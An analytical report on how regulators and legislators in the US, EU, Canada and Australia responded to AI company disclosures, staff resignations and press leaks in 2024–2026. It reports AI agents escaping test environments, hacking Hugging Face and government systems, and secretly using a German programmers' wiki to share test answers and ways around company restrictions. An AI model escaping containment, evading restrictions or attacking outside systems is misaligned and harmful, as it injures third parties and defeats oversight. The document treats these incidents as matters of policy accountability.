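OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asks developers about outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

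These requests are inquiries (grade 1). Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations (grade 2), which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies to their requests.

The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk.

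A staff report could help the Commission avoid this dispute. Giving the Commission misleading answers is a violation in itself, whether or not the underlying test was exempt. For example, an employee who knows that a company's reply left out an earlier escape could give the AI Office a much easier case to prove. Call and colleagues' data on financial fraud also suggest that an informant is especially valuable to officials who already have an open case.

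### Where a staff report could have arrived first

In all three episodes, officials acted on information from companies, so none shows what a government would do with a report from staff. The companies also controlled what officials learned and when. Amazon's motives for speaking are unknown, OpenAI waited 29 days to send an email, and OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Commission documents that did not answer its questions.

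An employee's clearest opportunity to report came during the 29 days. By 12 August someone on OpenAI's security team knew that an agent had broken into a government system. A message to the Australian government that day could have involved its officials four weeks earlier. But a message to the same public inbox would have waited for the same daily sweep, and Services Australia might have trusted an unsigned tip less than an email from OpenAI that offered supporting evidence.

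The risk that a report never reaches the right official can outweigh the advantage of telling a more powerful authority. In the illustrative comparison for the San Francisco memo, a confidential report about danger alone had little chance of success because California's Attorney General probably had no power over the problem. If the AI Office had a 50% chance of having that power and the other guesses stayed the same, the report's chance of success would rise from 3% to 14%. If the chance of reaching someone able to use that power then dropped from 90% to 65%, the report's chance of success would fall to 10%, the same as the public resignation's.

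## Resignations and open letters

The 10% figure for a public resignation was also a guess. Enough people have now left AI companies with a public warning to compare that figure with real cases, and most of those warnings led to no official action that anyone can trace to them. The main exception is Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, though officials were already planning much of what they did next.

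### Warnings from 2023 to July 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the technology's dangers. That October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report the training of very large models and share safety test results. The order was a binding rule (grade 4) until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress passed no law. Biden would very probably have signed the order without Hinton, who was one of many people warning about AI. ChatGPT had appeared five months before Hinton left, and in March 2023 more than a thousand people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

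Jan Leike's complaint a year later was more specific. He had co-led the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI much smarter than people. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to that work. In a July 2024 inquiry, Brian Schatz's group of senators asked whether the company would keep the promise. Leike's complaint probably helped prompt the question, although the press had also reported on the promise by then.

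The February 2026 departures that Barrett reported seem to have had even less effect. One of the researchers who left, Mrinank Sharma, had led safeguards research at Anthropic and wrote that the world was in peril from several crises at once, including AI. His warning was too broad to give officials a specific decision to investigate, and no government is known to have acted on it.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a petition asking the US government to support a mechanism that would help "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The petition had about 85 times as many signatories as the Right to Warn letter of 2024, and it asked for something a government could do. Even so, no inquiry or rule is known to have resulted from it.

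One possible reason is that signing carried little risk. A company can't easily fire a thousand people for signing the same petition, so under signalling theory each name is weak evidence of sincerity. The petition also competed for attention with the Hugging Face breach, which became public the same month and gave legislators a more concrete problem to work on.

### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

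Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was quitting and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC11's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

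Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

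Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Officials could therefore know that he had given something up, but not how much. He also had little reason to report confidentially. He trained models rather than assessing their risks, so he was probably not a covered employee under SB 53 and gave up little legal protection by going public.

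Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes him as saying that they continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible rivals.

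Neither Hubinger nor Marks resigned. Two years earlier, all four serving OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously, so it was new for a senior employee to say this openly and keep their job. Two other researchers, Joe Benton and Josh Engels, left for METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit as well. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) says he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson was better placed than Coxon to know how the company's published claims compared with its test results, but his departure drew much less attention from officials, perhaps partly because House members had gone home to campaign.

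### What officials did next

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days of Coxon's posts, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Calls like these don't qualify for even the lowest grade of state action, and neither does introducing a bill. The table lists the more concrete steps.

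| Date in 2026 | What officials did | Main reason or subject | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Representative Greg Casar presses Anthropic for fuller answers | Its models' attacks on outside systems | 1 |
| By 15 September | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal ask for a vote on their AI bill | Agents hacking public websites and systems | None |
| 18 September | California's governor orders a review of AI safety law | Hacking by agents, apparent bioweapon attempts and calls for regulation | 1 |
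| 5 October | New York City Council schedules a hearing and invites Coxon | A package of AI safety bills | 1 |
| 29 October | 20 House Democrats question OpenAI | Its firing of three safety researchers | 1 |
| By 4 December | Members of Congress put forward three major AI bills | Frontier AI risks | None |

Only the New York hearing is directly linked to Coxon. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that council speaker Julie Menin had asked him to testify alongside representatives of large AI companies. She had also urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward. But a city council has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains its models.

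California and the FTC took stronger action in the same months, but California's investigation of OpenAI was already open when Coxon resigned, and the FTC's probably was too. Coxon's warning was the most widely read ever posted by an AI employee, but as far as the public record shows, it led directly to no action above grade 1 in its first three months.

### The Senate bill that stalled

Some reports credited Coxon with much more. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his resignation had brought Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune onto the same bill, and called Cruz a co-sponsor. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that created a catastrophic risk. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the resignation had largely motivated the bill, citing the news site Semafor.

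Semafor's own story, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), made a weaker claim. It reported that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and that sources saw the senators' unreleased draft as the only bill with a chance before 2027. The senators confirmed they were working on it. Klobuchar said she was seeking a bipartisan agreement on "commonsense guardrails", and Cruz posted that he was working with her and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The draft had not been introduced, so no one could co-sponsor it.

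Coxon can't have been the reason the senators began. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Klobuchar said at a hearing on 30 July, almost six weeks before Coxon resigned, that she and Thune would advance an AI bill "immediately" after the August recess. Congress had not yet returned from that recess when Gold reported on 10 September that the bill might appear the following week, so the senators were roughly on the schedule Klobuchar had announced in July. Coxon may have made them more eager to keep to it.

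They didn't keep to it. The day after that story, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that negotiators were debating whether companies should have to show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. By 16 September the chance to act before the elections had almost gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

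On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election. He said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement.

Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, relaying a report by the political news outlet Punchbowl, says that the same three senators had been close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. A warning of extinction does little to settle this dispute over enforcement, because senators could agree with everything Coxon wrote and still disagree about that power.

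### Bills drafted before he resigned

The Senate draft and at least one other proposal predated the resignation. The next table shows when each of the main federal proposals became public.

| Proposal | Became public | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | 2025 | Create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | July 2026 | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns in some emergencies |
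| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Require audits, incident reports and risk assessments |
| Klobuchar, Thune and Cruz's draft | July 2026 | Address catastrophic risks |
| Sanders and Casar's proposal | September 2026 | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
| MONITOR Act | By early December 2026 | Require federal approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | By early December 2026, as a draft | Put government evaluators inside AI companies |

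Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day with five original co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill is so detailed that Obernolte was probably preparing it before the breach, though the breach may explain why people paid attention to it.

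Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal is the one that can most plausibly be called a response to Coxon. Sanders quoted the resignation statement when he announced that he would "soon be introducing legislation" to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, so by his own account he had not yet introduced a bill. The idea may be slightly older than the resignation, since The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote the day after his announcement that he had "recently proposed" such a law, and Hajdari (2026) mentioned a new push in Congress for a ban as background to the resignation. A pause passed by Congress would be grade 5, but that was very unlikely in 2026, with Republicans in control of both chambers and a president opposed to AI regulation.

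By December the serious proposals had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three major bills, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft whose three backers include one Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

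The bills differ in how much they require. The MONITOR Act amounts to a licensing system. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some harm their models cause and would let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

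None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable political shift. In July the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Legislators became more ambitious between July and December, and Coxon is one possible reason. The White House also became more demanding. Its SI Force set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. That would count as a binding rule (grade 4) only if the government could punish a company for missing it.

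### Incidents, elections and the companies' own warnings

Legislators often cited the summer's incidents to explain their actions. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that agent "swarms" hacking into public systems had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes passages of their letter about the hacking, not the resignation. Casar first wrote to Anthropic on 10 August about incidents in which its models attacked outside systems. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had withheld the logs outsiders would need to test its assurances.

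On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined a coalition that wrote to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). The coalition cited "multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts" as reasons to pass binding safety standards with mandatory independent audits. It treated whistleblower protection as an additional measure rather than a minimum demand.

The incidents explain what the bills were about better than the resignation does, but they don't explain the timing of the September alarm as well. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their models' escapes weeks earlier, and Congress had been away for most of the time since. If the escapes alone had been enough, members would probably have called for action throughout July and August, or waited until they returned. Instead, dozens spoke up within three days of Coxon's posts, while many were still outside Washington.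 Some may have planned to raise the subject on their return, but the resignation very probably determined when they did.

Coxon was not the only industry figure to speak out. The day before he resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress to pass a safety law before it adjourned. By 14 September, leaders of some of the largest companies had called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell around the world. Coxon may have prompted some of these leaders to speak, but not Pachocki, who had already spoken. Legislators worried about harming a profitable industry had more reason to listen once its own executives were asking for restraint.

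The November elections gave candidates a reason to respond to a frightening story that millions of voters had seen, but also took away the time needed to pass legislation. On 11 September the House had four working days left before a six-week recess. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick path to a law.

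The people who controlled the timetable weren't persuaded either. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Many Democrats spoke of dealing with AI in 2027, if they won. They won both chambers, and the strongest bills appeared a month later. The election explains those bills at least as well as the resignation does, because members now had some prospect of passing them. They would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

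Coxon probably had some effect on Congress, but a limited one. His posts brought the discussion forward by days or weeks and made members of both parties willing to talk about extinction. They may also have given Sanders the occasion for a new proposal. The other bills in the table either predate his posts or are better explained by other causes, and none had become law.

### Opinion or evidence

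The senior Democrat on one congressional committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility. Others could object that Coxon had published no test results or documents and had only told the public what he thought might happen, which anyone could have done. They could also object that his expertise was in training models.

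The News International argues that Congress ignored Hinton, Leike and other earlier critics but could not so easily dismiss Coxon's warning, because Hubinger, a serving head of research, endorsed it within a day. This is partly right. Coxon's best-known sentence said that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That is a factual claim about what his colleagues think, which they can confirm. After Hubinger and Marks replied, it was much harder to call Coxon a lone eccentric.

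The colleagues confirmed only that they held the belief, not that it was true. They worked at one company, read much of the same research and talked to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had reached the same view separately. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was a personal estimate, which an official couldn't have checked or used in court.

Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was closer to evidence, because it described the state of the company's work. Such a remark would matter most to an Attorney General if the company had told the public the opposite. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a company does not make a false statement by admitting that a problem is unsolved.

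It's also unclear how much the confirmation mattered compared with the other changes. Hinton was far better known than Coxon and had spent decades on the subject, but in May 2023 no AI agent had broken into another company's systems. Coxon had the confirmation, the incidents and an election season at the same time. A similar resignation that serving colleagues did not support would help separate their effects. Robinson's is the closest example, and it drew less response, but it also came during the recess and after a month of similar news.

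Anthropic had assured Casar that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in its three incidents. Casar's letter shows that he wanted the logs and the results of the company's follow-up experiments, which might have shown whether this was true. Coxon's posts did not provide this evidence, but an employee with access to it could have. Under SB 53, though, a covered employee would have been safer sending it to California's Attorney General than to Casar.

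### Whether to leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). There is a good case for his advice whether or not officials respond. Frontier developers need a small pool of skilled people, and those who leave stop helping to build systems they consider dangerous. They also escape the pressure to keep quiet to protect their pay or shares.

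Staff who resign lose access to internal test results. Those most likely to follow Bengio's advice and leave are also the most likely to recognise a dangerous result and report it. If they all left, an AI company would still produce such results, but fewer people inside would think that an outsider ought to see them.

By a rough calculation, staying at a lab can be about as likely to lead to state action as resigning publicly. Suppose a safety researcher has a 20% chance each year of finding proof that her company broke the law, such as the false claim in the San Francisco memo. If she stays for three years, she has a 49% chance of finding some. In the earlier illustrative figures, a confidential report of that kind had a 22% chance of leading to state action, so staying has about an 11% chance of success, compared with 10% for resigning publicly today over a lawful danger.

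If she found nothing, or officials ignored her, she could still resign at the end of the three years. That would raise the total chance to about 20%, if the two attempts are independent. But waiting until late 2029 makes little sense for someone who believes, as Coxon said his colleagues do, that disaster could come by the end of the decade. She would also need to keep her job and her access to sensitive results, and OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in the autumn suggests that she couldn't count on either.

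Staying makes more sense for people who see test results, incident logs or drafts of safety reports, at least if they are prepared to report what they find. Robinson probably gave up more of this access than Coxon did. Leaving looks like the better choice for someone like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable and may not have qualified for SB 53's protection. Hubinger's case is harder to judge. People took his reply seriously because he still ran alignment science at Anthropic, and it probably would not have had the same effect a year after he left. But he can keep making such replies only as long as Anthropic tolerates them.

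Benton and Engels's move to METR avoids part of the dilemma. Staff who become outside evaluators no longer work for the developer, but they can sometimes see its internal records. METR and Redwood Research's findings on the Hugging Face breach were more useful to officials than any resignation statement of 2026. But the investigators, unlike OpenAI's employees, needed the company's permission to learn about the breach, and they had to accept limits on what they examined.

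## Leaks to the press

An employee who leaks to a reporter keeps their job and their access to test results if nobody identifies them. Vox's stories about OpenAI's exit agreements relied on leaks, and so did the first stories based on Frances Haugen's Facebook documents. Five other stories about AI companies, published between July 2024 and September 2026, give a rough idea of the official response. Officials usually asked questions within days, but none of the five has clearly led to anything stronger than an inquiry.

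### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

The fastest response followed Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), published on 14 August. The reporter, Horwitz, had obtained more than 200 pages of internal rules on what Meta's chatbots could say. The rules, which Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved, permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters did not say who supplied the document. Staff and contractors worked from these rules, so many people could have had a copy.

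Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had made its first change before any official reacted, deleting the passages about romance with children after Reuters sent it questions.

The next day Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He relied on the press reports, told the company to preserve its records and demanded documents (Hawley, 2025). *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), from Hawley's office, announced that the subcommittee he chaired would investigate whether Meta's AI products enabled criminal harm to children and whether the company had misled the public. Senator Schatz's office (2025) released another letter to Meta on 19 August.

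Some of these senators had been worried for years. The letter from Senator Markey's office cites the Reuters story and his own September 2023 letter to Zuckerberg about chatbots. The *Wall Street Journal* had also reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with teenagers. A company can describe bad chatbot behaviour as a malfunction, but the leaked rules showed that Meta's lawyers had approved some of it.

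On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about children's safety. BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* reports that Meta announced stricter protections for teenagers late that month, after this letter and the criticism from Congress. On 11 September, the FTC ordered Meta, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. Companies must answer such orders, but the FTC issued them for a study, not a case against any company, so they are grade 1.

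The leak very probably caused Hawley's inquiry, given the one-day gap and his own explanation. It is less certain that the leak contributed to the FTC's orders. On 26 August the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which gave the FTC another reason to question the whole industry. Texas's Attorney General opened a formal investigation of Meta (grade 2) on 18 August, but it concerned chatbots that posed as mental health services, so work on it may have begun before the leak.

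Hawley could do more about Meta than Grassley could about OpenAI's contracts, because Hawley's party controlled the Senate and he chaired the subcommittee. Zuckerberg still declined to testify, although Meta handed over some material. After a hearing in September, Hawley also asked other developers for documents, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

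### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 20 February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had known about the attacker's ChatGPT account since June 2025. Heise's *Rampage in Canada* attributes the report to people familiar with the matter, who could be staff, former staff or outsiders.

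OpenAI's automatic systems flagged conversations about gun violence. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, and that management decided against it. The company banned the account instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) shows that OpenAI had confirmed the ban by that evening.

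OpenAI told The Standard and other outlets that the account had not met its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm. It also said it had contacted the police after the attack. Investigators therefore already had a confidential company report, and the leak mainly informed the public and politicians. The leak also revealed that some staff had wanted to warn the police, which OpenAI had little reason to volunteer.

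Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa, and they met on 24 February, four days after the story. He demanded an explanation of when the company alerts police, so this counts as an inquiry (grade 1). He had little law to apply because Canada's proposed AI act had lapsed in January 2025 and no rule clearly required a chatbot company to report a threatening user.

OpenAI soon told the government that it had changed its criteria and would now refer an account like this one to the police. Two months later, Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) reported that Altman had written to residents saying he was "deeply sorry". The company made these decisions itself, though the prospect of new laws probably encouraged them.

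A confidential report could have been far more useful than the leak, but only in June 2025. One of the dozen employees could have called the police against managers' wishes, at some risk of being fired. It's hard to know whether the police would have acted, since the account described violence but gave them no crime to investigate.

### Two stories about OpenAI in July 2024

The two oldest leaks concerned risks that had not yet hurt anyone. On 4 July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI because they thought the hacker was a private individual and no customer data had been stolen. The newspaper's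 sources were two unnamed people.

Eight days later the *Washington Post*, also citing unnamed insiders, reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Brian Schatz's group of senators sent their letter on 22 July, 18 days after the first story and 10 days after the second. They asked about OpenAI's safety commitments, how it would stop foreign adversaries from stealing its models, and whether it would let the government test its next major model before release. The *Times* story may have prompted the question about theft, but companies and officials had worried about Chinese espionage for years, so the senators might have asked it anyway.

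No regulator had clear power over either matter. President Biden's 2023 order on sharing safety test results set no minimum time for testing. The FBI could have pursued the hacker, but OpenAI had no general duty to report a theft that involved no customer data.

OpenAI did make one concession, which was to offer the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, early access to its next major model. Altman wrote on 1 August that the company was arranging this, and OpenAI and the institute signed an agreement on 29 August. The senators' question may have hastened this, but Anthropic, which had not had a similar leak, signed a similar agreement the same day.

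A later story on the same subject had even less effect. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers to check new models from months to days. The story cited eight people familiar with the testing, more than either of the 2024 stories. No official inquiry appears to have followed.

### The German website

Outside researchers discovered the most recent incident. In late August 2026 Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety non-profit, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found thousands of messages on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers. OpenAI's agents had been using the site since May to share test answers and ways around the company's restrictions. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

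The researchers could show what the agents had done, but information about what OpenAI knew came from insiders. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), two people said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people described resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, to a wider investigation of its agents' behaviour. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after the story appeared on 4 September.

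The European Commission responded three days after the story. AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that the Commission had received an incident report and was "looking into it". The Brussels Times headlined its article *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), but the spokesman did not announce a formal investigation.

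The Commission would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived. If it came before 4 September, officials had known for some time and said nothing in public until the leak. If it came afterwards, the leak may have led OpenAI to file it. It is also unclear whether the company was late. Nolan gives the AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents as 15 days, or two for the worst, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets no deadline for this kind of event.

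US Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI seven sets of questions on 9 September. In the letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), he asked for a list of every website the agents had used and the date OpenAI found out. He cited the researchers' report rather than Reuters' unnamed sources, so he might have written without the leak. But his first question, which demanded a list of all escapes, came from a remark by another insider, an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

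Hawley also wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that "new, disturbing evidence" about the July breach prompted his letter. WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press report, connects that week's activity partly to Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Coxon's resignation is less likely to have prompted Blumenthal's letter, which discusses the incidents in detail and does not mention him.

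Members of Congress had been asking OpenAI about such incidents before the leak. In a letter dated 2 September, Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested in August. Casar and Representative Pat Ryan had also asked whether there were other cases like the Hugging Face breach, and Ryan said OpenAI had refused to answer. Two days after Casar's complaint, Reuters reported another such case. The information came from the researchers and the insiders, while Casar and Ryan had no power to compel OpenAI to answer.

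The Commission has that power but hasn't visibly used it over the website. Stanciuc's account of the formal investigations the Commission was preparing in December does not mention the German site.

### Which leaks got a fast response

| Story | Source | Days to first official response | Grade | Identifiable victims | Existing legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Internal document from an unknown supplier | 1 | 1 | Children who used the chatbots | FTC and state attorneys general |
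| German website, September 2026 | Outside researchers and unnamed insiders | 3 (EU spokesman), 5 (senator's letter) | 1 | The site's moderator and users | EU only |
| Tumbler Ridge account, February 2026 | Unnamed people | 4 | 1 | Eight dead, about 25 injured | Very little |
| GPT-4o's safety tests, July 2024 | Unnamed insiders | 10 | 1 | None | None |
| OpenAI's 2023 breach, July 2024 | Two unnamed people | 18, if the senators' letter counts | 1 at most | OpenAI itself | Over the hacker, but not over OpenAI's silence |

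Officials responded most slowly to the stories about stolen model designs and a badly tested model, even though either could in principle contribute to a catastrophe. Chatbots that flirt with children can do serious harm, but not on that scale. Officials weren't necessarily wrong to put the chatbots first, since they had the document about them and could only guess at the other dangers.

Whether a story had identifiable victims better explains the order of the answers. The two stories with obvious human victims got answers in one and four days, and the two with no victims outside the company took 10 and 18. The exception is the German website story, which got an answer in three days even though the agents did little harm beyond cluttering an old wiki, probably because the Hugging Face breach had already made officials anxious about escaped agents.

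Timing is another possible explanation. Both slow responses were in 2024, when fewer politicians followed AI closely, and the three fast ones came later. But if political attention were all that mattered, the *Financial Times* story of April 2025 should have got a faster response than the *Post*'s story about testing, and it seems to have got none. This is only one case, but it suggests that it is still hard to interest officials in a leak about poor testing when there has been no accident or victim.

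Existing legal power had less to do with how quickly the state responded. In four of the five cases, a legislator or minister asked the first formal questions, which they can do without any law on the subject. Legal power mattered more for getting answers. The FTC could order seven companies to respond because consumer protection law already covered them, while the Schatz group could only request a reply.

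Leaks can also strengthen an inquiry that a company report has started. On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Reuters cited sources who said the company had not noticed the attack for a week. Eleven days later, several states sent OpenAI a letter that cites the Reuters story (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI's admission would probably have prompted a letter anyway, but the leak allowed the states to make a more pointed complaint, that the company hadn't been watching its agents.

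### What leaking costs

The most common penalty is dismissal. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the document was a safety paper he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent the board a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, but OpenAI denied firing him for it. Meta said in February 2025 that it had fired about 20 people for leaking and expected to fire more.

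Reporters usually protect their sources, and California's constitution shields them from contempt of court if they refuse to name one. But a company may be able to identify a leaker without the reporter's help if its own records show who opened a file. The leaker of Meta's rules was fairly safe if hundreds of people had opened them, while a leaker among the dozen or so people who discussed the Tumbler Ridge account would be much easier to identify.

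American whistleblower statutes rarely protect people who go to the press, so an employee fired for leaking usually has no claim. If the company sues over a trade secret, a court can double the damages for a wilful and malicious leak. Criminal charges are less likely, because the federal law against stealing trade secrets requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner.

These risks push cautious people towards telling a reporter what they know without handing over documents, which makes the leak easier to deny. Meta had to admit that its rules were real, and Hawley cited the admission in his letter. OpenAI could call the claim about its lawyers false, and no outsider could check who was right.

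A leak can also lose context as it spreads. Blumenthal, relying on the *New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research data on only one week of its agents' activity. Mission Local reported that the two groups' investigation covered 18 days. The *Times* may have been describing one kind of data, but OpenAI could use a mismatch like this to dispute the rest of a letter. An employee who reports to an agency in confidence can correct such a mistake later, while an unnamed source has to ask the reporter to do it, and each further contact increases the risk of discovery.

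The Tumbler Ridge story also left out how many other accounts OpenAI's reviewers had seriously considered reporting to the police. Officials need that number to set a sensible threshold for reporting. Suppose reviewers seriously considered reporting 500 accounts a year, and one belonged to a future killer. A rule that would have caught the killer might also have sent police to 499 people who were never going to hurt anyone.

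A reporter's request for comment also warns the company. Meta deleted the passages about children before Reuters published, and Hawley then had to demand that it preserve its records. If the same document had gone to the FTC confidentially, the agency could have ordered Meta to hand over its drafts and approvals before the company knew anyone had complained. That would have helped only if the FTC had chosen to act, and no public anger would have pushed it to do so.

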